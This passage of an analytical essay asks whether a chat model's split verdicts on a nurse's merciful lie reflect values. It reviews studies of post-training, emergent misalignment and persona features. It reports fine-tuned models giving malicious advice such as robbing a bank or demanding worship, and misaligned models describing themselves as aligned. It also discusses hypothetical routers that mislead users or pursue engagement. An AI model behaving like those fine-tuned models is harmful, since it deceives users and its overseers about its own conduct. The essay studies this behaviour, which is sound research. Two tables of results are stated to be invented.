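The nearest measurement of such a change concerns advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, sorted replies to people's personal problems into five "advisory personas". They use the term for the approach of a single reply, not for a lasting character. Their "Healer" comforts people while respecting their ability to decide for themselves, and their "Stoic" challenges people constructively. The researchers followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, through its post-training on 1,652 situations:

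| Stage of training | Share of Healer replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% |
| After training on sample answers | 70.2% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 78.2% |
| Final model | 74.0% |

The odds of a Healer reply rose nearly eightfold from the first stage of training to the last. If the odds of a gentle verdict on the nurse rose as much, a chat model with a gentle weight of 0.6 would have had a weight of 0.16 as a base model. A near-even split after post-training therefore doesn't imply that the two characters were equally common in the pretraining text.

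Kumar and colleagues found the rise in Healer replies with all three models they used as judges, but found a decline in overall variety with only one. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were even more uniform. On a related set of situations, 91% to 99.8% of their replies were Healer replies, compared with 46% of human replies.

Post-training can make an approach rare without eliminating it. When the target was a constructive challenge, the final Olmo model produced one within six attempts in only 7.9% of cases. Guidance based on a human reply raised this to about 22%.

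Evidence from activations also suggests that post-training mostly adjusts what pre-training has already formed. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from successive versions of Olmo 3's base model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished chat model. Training on sample answers weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened mainly in the next stage, when the model learned from preferences between answers. However, the earliest vectors only loosely resembled the final ones, and each vector represents a single trait, such as humour, rather than a whole character.

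Zhou and colleagues found that post-training can make a model more responsive to personas in general but less responsive to a particular attribute.

### When a split survives post-training

If a chat model's answers about the nurse are still split, there are several possible explanations. Post-training may have contained nothing relevant to merciful lies, which would leave the original characters in place. It may have rewarded comfort in some episodes and strict honesty in others. Or it may have produced a single Assistant who sees both sides and has no settled way of choosing between them.

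Another possibility is that post-training assembled the Assistant from pieces of several characters. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) allow a persona to write formally at work and casually to friends, but require its values to stay consistent. They worry that the usual Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers and inherits whatever those speakers valued. Such an Assistant could have both a carer's attitude to comfort and a lawyer's attitude to truth. Contradictory values would keep it from being one coherent persona under their definition, but neither verdict would come from a separate character.

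Minder and colleagues tried to prevent this by introducing the desired character during pre-training. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the training documents. Later training on conversations attached this character to the Assistant, a step they call persona binding. They tested the models on two-choice dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a drug trial or hide them so that patients keep access to a life-saving drug.

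Models trained on the reflections throughout pre-training ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while those trained on them only at the end, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest. In the larger of two model sizes (three billion parameters), early reflections also reduced risky choices by about 19 percentage points more than late ones did. When the conversations in post-training didn't match the character from pre-training, the binding failed and the benefits shrank. Moral priorities can therefore depend on how well the two stages fit. But these rankings combine many dilemmas, so they don't show whether a poor fit makes a model give opposite answers to the same dilemma.

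A researcher could trace a split to its source using an open model with published intermediate versions. The researcher asks the base model and each later version about the nurse and three other dilemmas in the same run, using a dialogue format that the base model can follow. Training then takes the place of a persona cue. If training has changed only how often each persona answers, the gentle and strict personas should each be as likely to approve in one version as in any other. If answers about the nurse are still split but no longer predict the verdict on the bus driver, post-training has probably replaced the two personas with one undecided Assistant.

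### Fine-tuning on harmful data

Ordinary post-training changes so many things that its effect on any one character is hard to isolate. The effect is easier to isolate with fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. Under the persona selection model, this fine-tuning shifts weight toward malicious personas, because an Assistant who secretly writes unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too.

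In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 examples of incorrect answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, which it had learned from the base model's activations. The search had three steps:

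1. Measure how much each feature's average activation rises after harmful fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features that rise most.
2. Steer the original model with each of them and see which ones cause malicious answers.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction and see whether the malicious answers stop.

The most effective feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models, so the feature causally influences the answers.

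Another experiment closely matches the Bayesian account of training. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made every set of incorrect advice more probable and nearly every set of correct advice less probable. This matters because the incorrect advice is evidence for the persona only if the persona makes it more probable. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, while the model's tested answers were still harmless. As with examples in a prompt, a persona's odds can rise for some time before its answers appear.

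The team also trained a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding insecure code. Before this training, the model's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". In the nurse case, a researcher could search the reasoning for statements about who is speaking. A different self-description in the disapproving runs would support the persona hypothesis. Its absence would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the fine-tuned models named another persona only some of the time.

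The change was easy to reverse. After 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the malicious answers had almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. We would expect such a quick recovery if the usual Assistant had become less likely to answer but remained available.

These results support a change in the weights on different personas, but not a switch to a single harmful persona. Several of the ten most effective features involved sarcasm, and different features caused different kinds of harm. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations without making answers less accurate, while a satire feature produced factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

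In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar variety in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusals and the Assistant's identity. Steering with one feature made Gemma 3 27B give malicious answers 62% of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different response to the same prompt, including a demand for worldwide worship.

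They also collected web documents that strongly activated these features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had derived from them did. A possible reason, under the persona selection model, is that a story about a villain is evidence that villains exist, whereas a harmful answer from the Assistant is evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues don't establish whether the question-and-answer form or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

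### When the characters themselves deteriorate

Changing the mixture weights changes how likely each character is to answer, but not the characters themselves. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. They compared three versions each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered, in character, the moral questionnaire from the earlier study of moral robustness, again with ten repetitions at temperature 0.1.

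GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. A histogram of these ratings could look split even if the model answered each item firmly, for example with 5 for care and 0 for authority.

To find real instability, one has to look at repeated answers from one persona to one item. With 100 personas and 30 items, there were 3,000 such combinations. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest of the ten ratings differed by at least four points in these cases:

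| Version of GPT-4o | Combinations with a range of four or more points |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 2 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 109 |

A model can give nearly opposite answers even when the persona prompt stays the same. This happened in only 3.6% of combinations, far too few to account for the two peaks in the pooled ratings.

It is also hard to infer the number of splits from the count of 109. One stray 0 among nine 5s produces a range of five points, so some of these cases may have only one real peak. But the low temperature probably hides many divided answers, as it did in the earlier study.

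The mixture hypothesis could explain the unstable cases if the model sometimes switched from the assigned persona to another. But the rating normally came first in the answer, before any sampled text could have caused a switch. Costa and Vicente also had the original models role-play toxic characters, which lowered their ratings for care and fairness. Models fine-tuned on insecure code generally kept those ratings high when they answered without a persona, so the toxic characters in this test can't explain the fine-tuned models' answers.

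General confusion is an unlikely cause in GPT-4o. All three versions correctly looked up a number in a short table 300 times out of 300, and the fine-tuned versions showed no clear loss on a test of general knowledge. On a personality questionnaire, fine-tuning on insecure code raised the share of extreme ratings from 30% to 60%, while the share was 27% after fine-tuning on secure code. The cause is less clear in Qwen3, because its answers to open questions became much less coherent after either kind of fine-tuning.

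Even harmless fine-tuning made personas less consistent. Across the four models, moral robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning itself. If a company's customised chat model gives split answers about the nurse, the researcher should ask the model it was built from the same question before looking for a gentle and a strict character.

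Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage in Qwen3's activations, which they recorded for 1,000 persona prompts. They estimated how many independent directions accounted for the differences between these activations. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about seven percentage points of that drop went beyond the effect of training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. The simplest kind of shift towards a toxic character would move every persona by the same amount in one direction. That would leave the number of directions unchanged, so it can't explain the drop, but more complicated changes of weight still could. Each version of the model came from a single training run.

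The weights in the mixture equation describe how often each persona answers, so they become hard to interpret if training has made the personas' views less distinct. Prompting the model separately for the gentle and strict Assistants would show whether their answers still differ.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Even a model that behaves badly in many situations may not have adopted one coherent bad character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and compared the resulting models' behavior with their descriptions of themselves. The models answered each of 350 questions ten times, and another model rated how harmful each answer was. In a separate task of 150 trials, the fine-tuned models were given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI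 and chose the one they resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Trials in which the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas, because their self-descriptions match their behaviour, and the others inverted personas. The same division appeared when each model was asked to pick its own answer from a pair. The model trained on financial advice picked 99% of its most harmful answers as its own. The model trained on insecure code picked only 14% of its most harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones.

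If an honest malicious character gave the harmful answers, it should also choose the misaligned description. None of the 150 trials produced that choice, so that character's weight in this task is probably below 2%. But a malicious character might lie about itself, and the model might select one character for practical questions and another for questions about its own nature. On other self-assessments, the inverted models did rate themselves as somewhat misaligned, scoring 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

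Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour more than those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description in the models' activations were almost at right angles, so a model could move along one without moving along the other. If Weckauff and colleagues are right, fine-tuning can change part of a character without changing the rest, and "the misaligned persona" covers several combinations of traits.

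Every model also gave harmful answers to more questions when the researchers took the worst of ten runs than when they used a single run, so harmful answers can vary between runs. A single character could produce this result. If a model had an independent 10% chance of answering harmfully on every question in every run, about 65% of questions would get at least one harmful answer in ten runs.

A model's description of itself is therefore a poor substitute for further dilemmas for interpreting its answer about the nurse. A model that condemns her lie may call itself compassionate, and one that calls itself strict may still excuse the bus driver. This mismatch could mean that the model is hypocritical or that different characters answered the two questions, but it could equally mean that training changed the model's view of honesty without creating a strict character.

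## What a split permits one to say about a model's values

After these tests, the researcher still has to interpret the 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals of the nurse. Concluding that the model accepts merciful lies would ignore 80 runs, and concluding that it has no values would generalize too far from one dilemma. Here, having a value means reliably favouring some acts or outcomes over others in many different situations.

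### Four claims

A researcher could make any of four claims:

1. The network has the value. It favours merciful lies, or opposes them, whichever character it is simulating.
2. The Assistant has the value. Other characters that the same network can simulate may not share it.
3. The model has stable proportions of characters with different values. For example, a gentle Assistant speaks in 60% of runs and a strict one in 40%.
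4. The results don't show any value.

A split that fails the wording checks leaves only the last of these. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gives an example. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers. When the later study reworded the prompt to remove the effects of framing and memorisation, 99% to 100% of GPT-4o's answers were utilitarian, so anyone who had inferred a value from its answers to the original prompt would have reached the wrong conclusion.

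The claim about the network makes the boldest prediction, which is that answers should lean the same way for every persona, and in stories and forum posts as well as in the Assistant's replies. A persona cue that reversed the verdict on the nurse would count against the claim. The partial inertia found in experiments with persona prompts slightly supports it, since something seems to pull different characters towards the same answers.

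Evidence from activations is less favourable. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it likes a task. When the model plays the default Assistant, its activations lie far along this direction for creative writing but not for writing a phishing email. When it plays an evil persona, they lie far along it for phishing. The network seems to use one scale for all its characters, but where a task falls depends on which character it is playing.

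A 60–40 split rules out the simplest claim about the Assistant's values, that it has a settled view of merciful lies. But the Assistant could value both kindness and honesty without having ranked them. In that case, its verdicts on the nurse and the bus driver should be nearly independent within a run, and its activations should show the same speaker whichever side it argues for. The researcher can also test this by removing one value from the story. If nearly every run approves when the nurse comforts the woman without lying, and nearly every run disapproves when she lies to hide her own mistake, the Assistant appears to have both values, and the split comes from the conflict between them.

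The claim that a model's split answers come from a mixture of characters must pass several tests. Verdicts on unrelated dilemmas must be correlated within a run, persona cues must change the sizes of the peaks but not their positions, and the two groups of runs must be distinguishable in the model's activations before the verdict. The proportions must also be stable. If the gentle character's weight drops from 0.6 to 0.3 after a harmless rewording, the 0.6 describes the original prompt rather than the model. Given enough runs, a near-zero correlation between verdicts on questions that each split the runs would refute the claim.

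### Two invented sets of results

Suppose two models both approve of the nurse in about 59% of runs. The researcher gives each of them the full series of tests, with these results:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of the lie when asked "approve?" and "oppose?" | 59% and 58% | 60% and 58% |
| Correlation between verdicts on the nurse and the bus driver | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Correlation between verdicts on the nurse and the judge | −0.77 | 0.02 |
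| Approval of the nurse after a cue that favours strictness | 39% | 39% |
| Runs with mixed verdicts on the nurse and the driver, before and after the cue | 10% and 10% | 47% and 48% |
| Accuracy of an early probe for the verdicts on the nurse and the driver | 84% and 80% | 75% and 59% |

Model A's results support a mixture. The negative correlation with the judge counts against mere repetition, and mixed verdicts were as rare with the cue as without it. The researcher can report that this prompt produces a gentle Assistant in about 60% of runs and a strict one in the rest if inserted verdicts have a much weaker effect than the model's own and the mixture weights hold on new dilemmas.

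Model B behaves like one undecided Assistant. The probe predicts the verdict on the nurse fairly well because the early reasoning leans towards comfort or honesty. For the bus driver, it does no better than always guessing approval, so the early text gives little evidence of which persona is speaking. With the two altered stories, each of which involves only one value, the researcher could show that this Assistant cares about both comfort and honesty but does not consistently rank one above the other. Without those stories, the split shows only that the Assistant gives firm verdicts it might not repeat.

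Persona cues alone would not have distinguished the two models, since approval of the nurse fell to 39% in both.

### Who could hold the value

On the simulator account, only characters have values, so it is a mistake to attribute values to the network, whatever the tests show. Model A has characters with different values, while Model B has a single character that holds two different values.

Shanahan urges caution even about words such as "believes" and "wants". The 2023 paper on role-play offered a way to apply them to characters without attributing human traits to the network. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein to argue that talk of consciousness gets its meaning only from what is public, notably bodies and behaviour in a shared world. A chat model has very little in common with us besides language. If we say that a person values honesty, we expect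 them to feel uneasy about lying and to keep their promises in the future, but we can't infer either from a model's condemnation of the nurse.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) proposes a vocabulary that avoids some of this difficulty. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires are defined the same way. This leaves open whether quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are real beliefs and desires. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has one about the shape of the apartment.

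Chalmers also asks what has these quasi-beliefs. The weights are an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and a single conversation may pass through machines in several cities. Chalmers therefore attributes the quasi-beliefs to the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains this with Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart, which a customer can use as one lasting object even though many machines implement it.

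On this view, the 200 runs are 200 different quasi-agents. About 120 approve of the nurse, 80 don't, and none contradicts itself. The split would then describe a population, and asking what the model values would be like asking what a town values.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one prompt can turn the assistant into a villain and instantly reverse its quasi-beliefs. Congdon argues that quasi-beliefs so easily displaced are predictions fitted to a context, not a psychological state. This is a good reason not to extend a result to every prompt. It's a weaker objection to describing the nurse runs, because none of them contains such a prompt, and a tendency that one sentence could remove may still predict the model's answers when that sentence is absent.

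Beckmann and Butlin think that Chalmers gives too little weight to personas. They defend three candidates for what might count as a mind:

- the model as it runs in one conversation;
- the part of a conversation in which one persona is active;
- the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears.

If each run keeps one persona throughout, Model A would contain 200 minds on either of the first two views. On the last view, it could contain only two, each speaking in many runs at once. But that view requires personas to occupy separate, stable regions of activation space. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such regions: the helpful Assistant, an evil persona, and a persona that says it is conscious. They compare small movements within a region to a person's changes of mood. A gentle Assistant and a strict one might both lie within the Assistant's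 region. They would then be two moods of one persona, even if they passed every test for a mixture.

Others disagree about whether characters have minds. Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting character is an illusion, since only the transcript and the weights connect one step of processing to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that characters have minds, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues for attributing beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense. The tests on the nurse can't settle this dispute and don't depend on it, since Birch and a defender of characters could agree on how often a run that condemns the nurse will condemn the bus driver.

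### Goals outside the personas

Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but that it is risky to attribute them to the network. They describe a range of views on whether anything besides the personas has goals.

On the *operating system* view, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and all goals belong to the characters inside it. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but these have no goals.

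On the *router* view, post-training creates a mechanism that selects which persona produces the answer. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the router could learn to switch to whichever persona holds a user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no persona had that goal.

On the *shoggoth* view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network is an agent with its own goals, perhaps very unlike human ones. It plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet, and could drop the role. If so, understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system's behavior.

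Marks and colleagues also consider intermediate cases. One persona might play another, or the network might simulate a story in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt without having planned to.

The router example shows how a system's behaviour can differ from the values of every character in it. Suppose a network simulates Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could act as a router and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though neither character lies.

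A similar router could affect the nurse study by selecting the gentle Assistant when a user seems to be grieving. Approval would then rise with signs of grief even if neither character changed its view. A router is less likely to explain the difference between the 120 and the 80, because there it could respond only to words the model had already sampled.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect most goals to come from personas. The first is that post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and the second is that a network can easily learn an assistant's behaviour by reusing its ability to simulate people. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, though they did not notice the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025.

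Behaviour outside the chat format also counts against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. An agent only pretending to be the Assistant might be expected to show goals of its own there. But Marks and colleagues also found a case in which the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not writing.

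### The coin-flip experiment

In this experiment, the model completes the user's side of a conversation. The user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the Assistant must do. In one example, heads means working out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to calculate how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The user's message stops just as the coin lands, and the model has to supply the result.

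In earlier tests by Anthropic, the dice problem was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program was among its least preferred. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and something else the other 11%. Counting only heads and tails, the preferred outcome had a probability of about 99% (0.88/0.89), though a fair coin should give 50%.

Marks and colleagues repeated this with every pairing of five preferred and five disliked tasks. They tested each pairing with both assignments of heads and tails, because a model might simply be more likely to output "heads", for a total of 50 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned substantially higher probabilities to the preferred outcomes. Its base model typically stayed near 50%, so the effect came from post-training.

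A purely predictive model should have no reason to load the coin. But each view of the network can accommodate the result:

- On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's.
- On the story view, the network has learned to predict situations in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.
- On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text, perhaps into every character that the network simulates. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage.

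They don't give an explanation for the router view. Perhaps the router chooses an Assistant-like speaker for the user's turn as well, but that would be hard to distinguish from leakage.

This effect is the most direct evidence here that a network has a value, since it reaches beyond the Assistant's own lines. It isn't proof, because leakage would explain it equally well. It could also be a general avoidance of harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise always changed the subject when asked to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even though the list was not part of a conversation. Testing pairs of harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would help separate preference from avoidance of harmful text.

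To test for leakage, a researcher could add a description of an Assistant that hates problems about dice. If the coin now lands more often on the side for the other task, the preference seems to follow the persona. Otherwise, either the description was too weak or something outside the persona is involved.

The same design would work for the nurse. Heads could mean the Assistant must write an essay defending her, and tails one condemning her. A strong preference for heads would suggest a leaning that the split in the Assistant's verdicts had hidden. A result near 50% would be harder to interpret, because a network with no preference and one with two balanced preferences would both produce it.

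### Coherent utilities

Mazeika and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have coherent value systems of their own, beyond biases repeated from the training data. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a reply to this kind of work, Mazeika's group asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted a number to each outcome, its utility, to explain the choices. The fitted utilities were highly coherent, especially in larger models, and models from different families converged on similar ones.

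The fitted model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In its general form, each outcome has an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If a model always chooses x, the difference in utility must be large. If it chooses x 60% of the time, the difference is only 0.25 of the combined standard deviation.

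This way of modelling choices hides what the nurse study is meant to detect. It treats inconsistent choices as random variation around one set of utilities, so it would assign both Model A and Model B a small utility difference in favour of the lie. Coherent majority choices don't rule out a mixture either. If a gentle character with a fixed ranking of outcomes speaks in 60% of runs, the majority choice will always follow that ranking, no matter how coherently the strict character disagrees in the other 40%.

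Later studies have confirmed the coherence but questioned its importance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, but the study reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the preferences a model states about described outcomes from those it shows when choosing real tasks. It cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in the choices models actually made.

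*LLMs Contain Multitudes* makes a different objection, that the context in which a company deploys a model changes the model's preferences. It also reviews earlier findings that answers to value questionnaires changed with prompt language, answer format and question order. Researchers introduced forced choices between pairs partly to avoid these problems. But a forced choice hides indifference, and a utility fitted in one context may not hold in another.

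Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word predictors can't be fully coherent even in principle, because their preferences between actions are bound to be intransitive. They can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so someone could keep charging them a small fee for each swap indefinitely. If this is right, models can't be perfectly rational, but they could still have values, just as people with intransitive preferences can.

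### People are inconsistent too

People's answers also vary with their mood and surroundings, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in models' judgements but accepts this point. It says the relevant question for someone who wants to replace human judges with a model is whether the model is more inconsistent than the judges are.

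Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values, such as security or kindness to others. Ten models answered the questions, and 47 people answered about 107 each. Both groups also completed a questionnaire about their values.

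The models' values looked stable. Each model's choices gave it a profile of ten values, and the correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99. Between people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Rewording the prompts barely changed how often the models chose each value. But the values they reported on the questionnaire correlated only weakly with their choices, at 0.32 on average. The correlation for people was slightly higher, at 0.41.

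Some of the contrast between models and people comes from having less data on each person. If a value appears in 10% of answers, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points for a person's 107 answers and about 0.24 points for a model's 15,000. Random error therefore made people's profiles look less alike. The researchers also set the temperature to its minimum, which would hide most splits. Even without that setting, a profile averaged over thousands of questions can stay the same while verdicts on one dilemma vary. The study is good evidence that models have stable average priorities, but it doesn't show that any model has a settled view of the nurse.

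Five questions appeared twice in each person's survey, with the options in a different order. People gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Two randomly chosen runs about the nurse would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). This is lower, but the nurse case was chosen because it divides the runs, whereas the 69.4% is an average over ordinary questions and may be higher because people remembered their first answers. Inconsistency on this scale isn't enough to deny that the Assistant has values.

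The comparison with moods is inexact, however. When people change their answers, something about them or their surroundings has usually changed. The closest equivalent for a model is a change in the prompt, but the prompt is the same in all 200 runs. We can't return a person to exactly the same state 200 times, so we don't know how often their verdict on the nurse would change if we could.

A stronger reply to the objection is that people carry memories and commitments from one occasion to the next. Someone who excuses the nurse on Monday and condemns her on Tuesday can notice the conflict, feel some pressure to explain it, and settle on one view. A model answering the same question in separate runs has no access to its answers from the other runs.

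Within a single conversation, though, models do have something like memory. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had started describing itself as conscious, and edited the model's stored activations for its earlier replies without changing the text. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards, it called itself a language model every time. The model had been using a stored trace of its earlier persona as well as the text.

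Models can also respond to a past position as if they were committed to it. Wang and Koch told eight models that a rating of a moral dilemma was their own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. The models were generally more influenced by ratings presented as their own, although the researchers had made them up. A record of past verdicts could therefore make new runs more consistent by drawing them toward the recorded verdicts, whether or not the record is accurate.

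Having a value doesn't seem to require memory either. Beckmann and Butlin mention a character in the television series *Pantheon*, an uploaded engineer whose captors erase his memory every day and run several copies of him at once, all with the same temperament and values. They also discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. He kept his memories, so memory apparently isn't enough to preserve a person's values.

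The reply therefore doesn't show that the Assistant has no values, but it does show why 200 runs aren't like 200 days in one person's life. A person who is torn about the nurse can think it over and reach a view that lasts, while an undecided Assistant can settle the question only for the current conversation. Unless something carries its conclusion into later conversations, the next run starts again with a 60% chance of approval.
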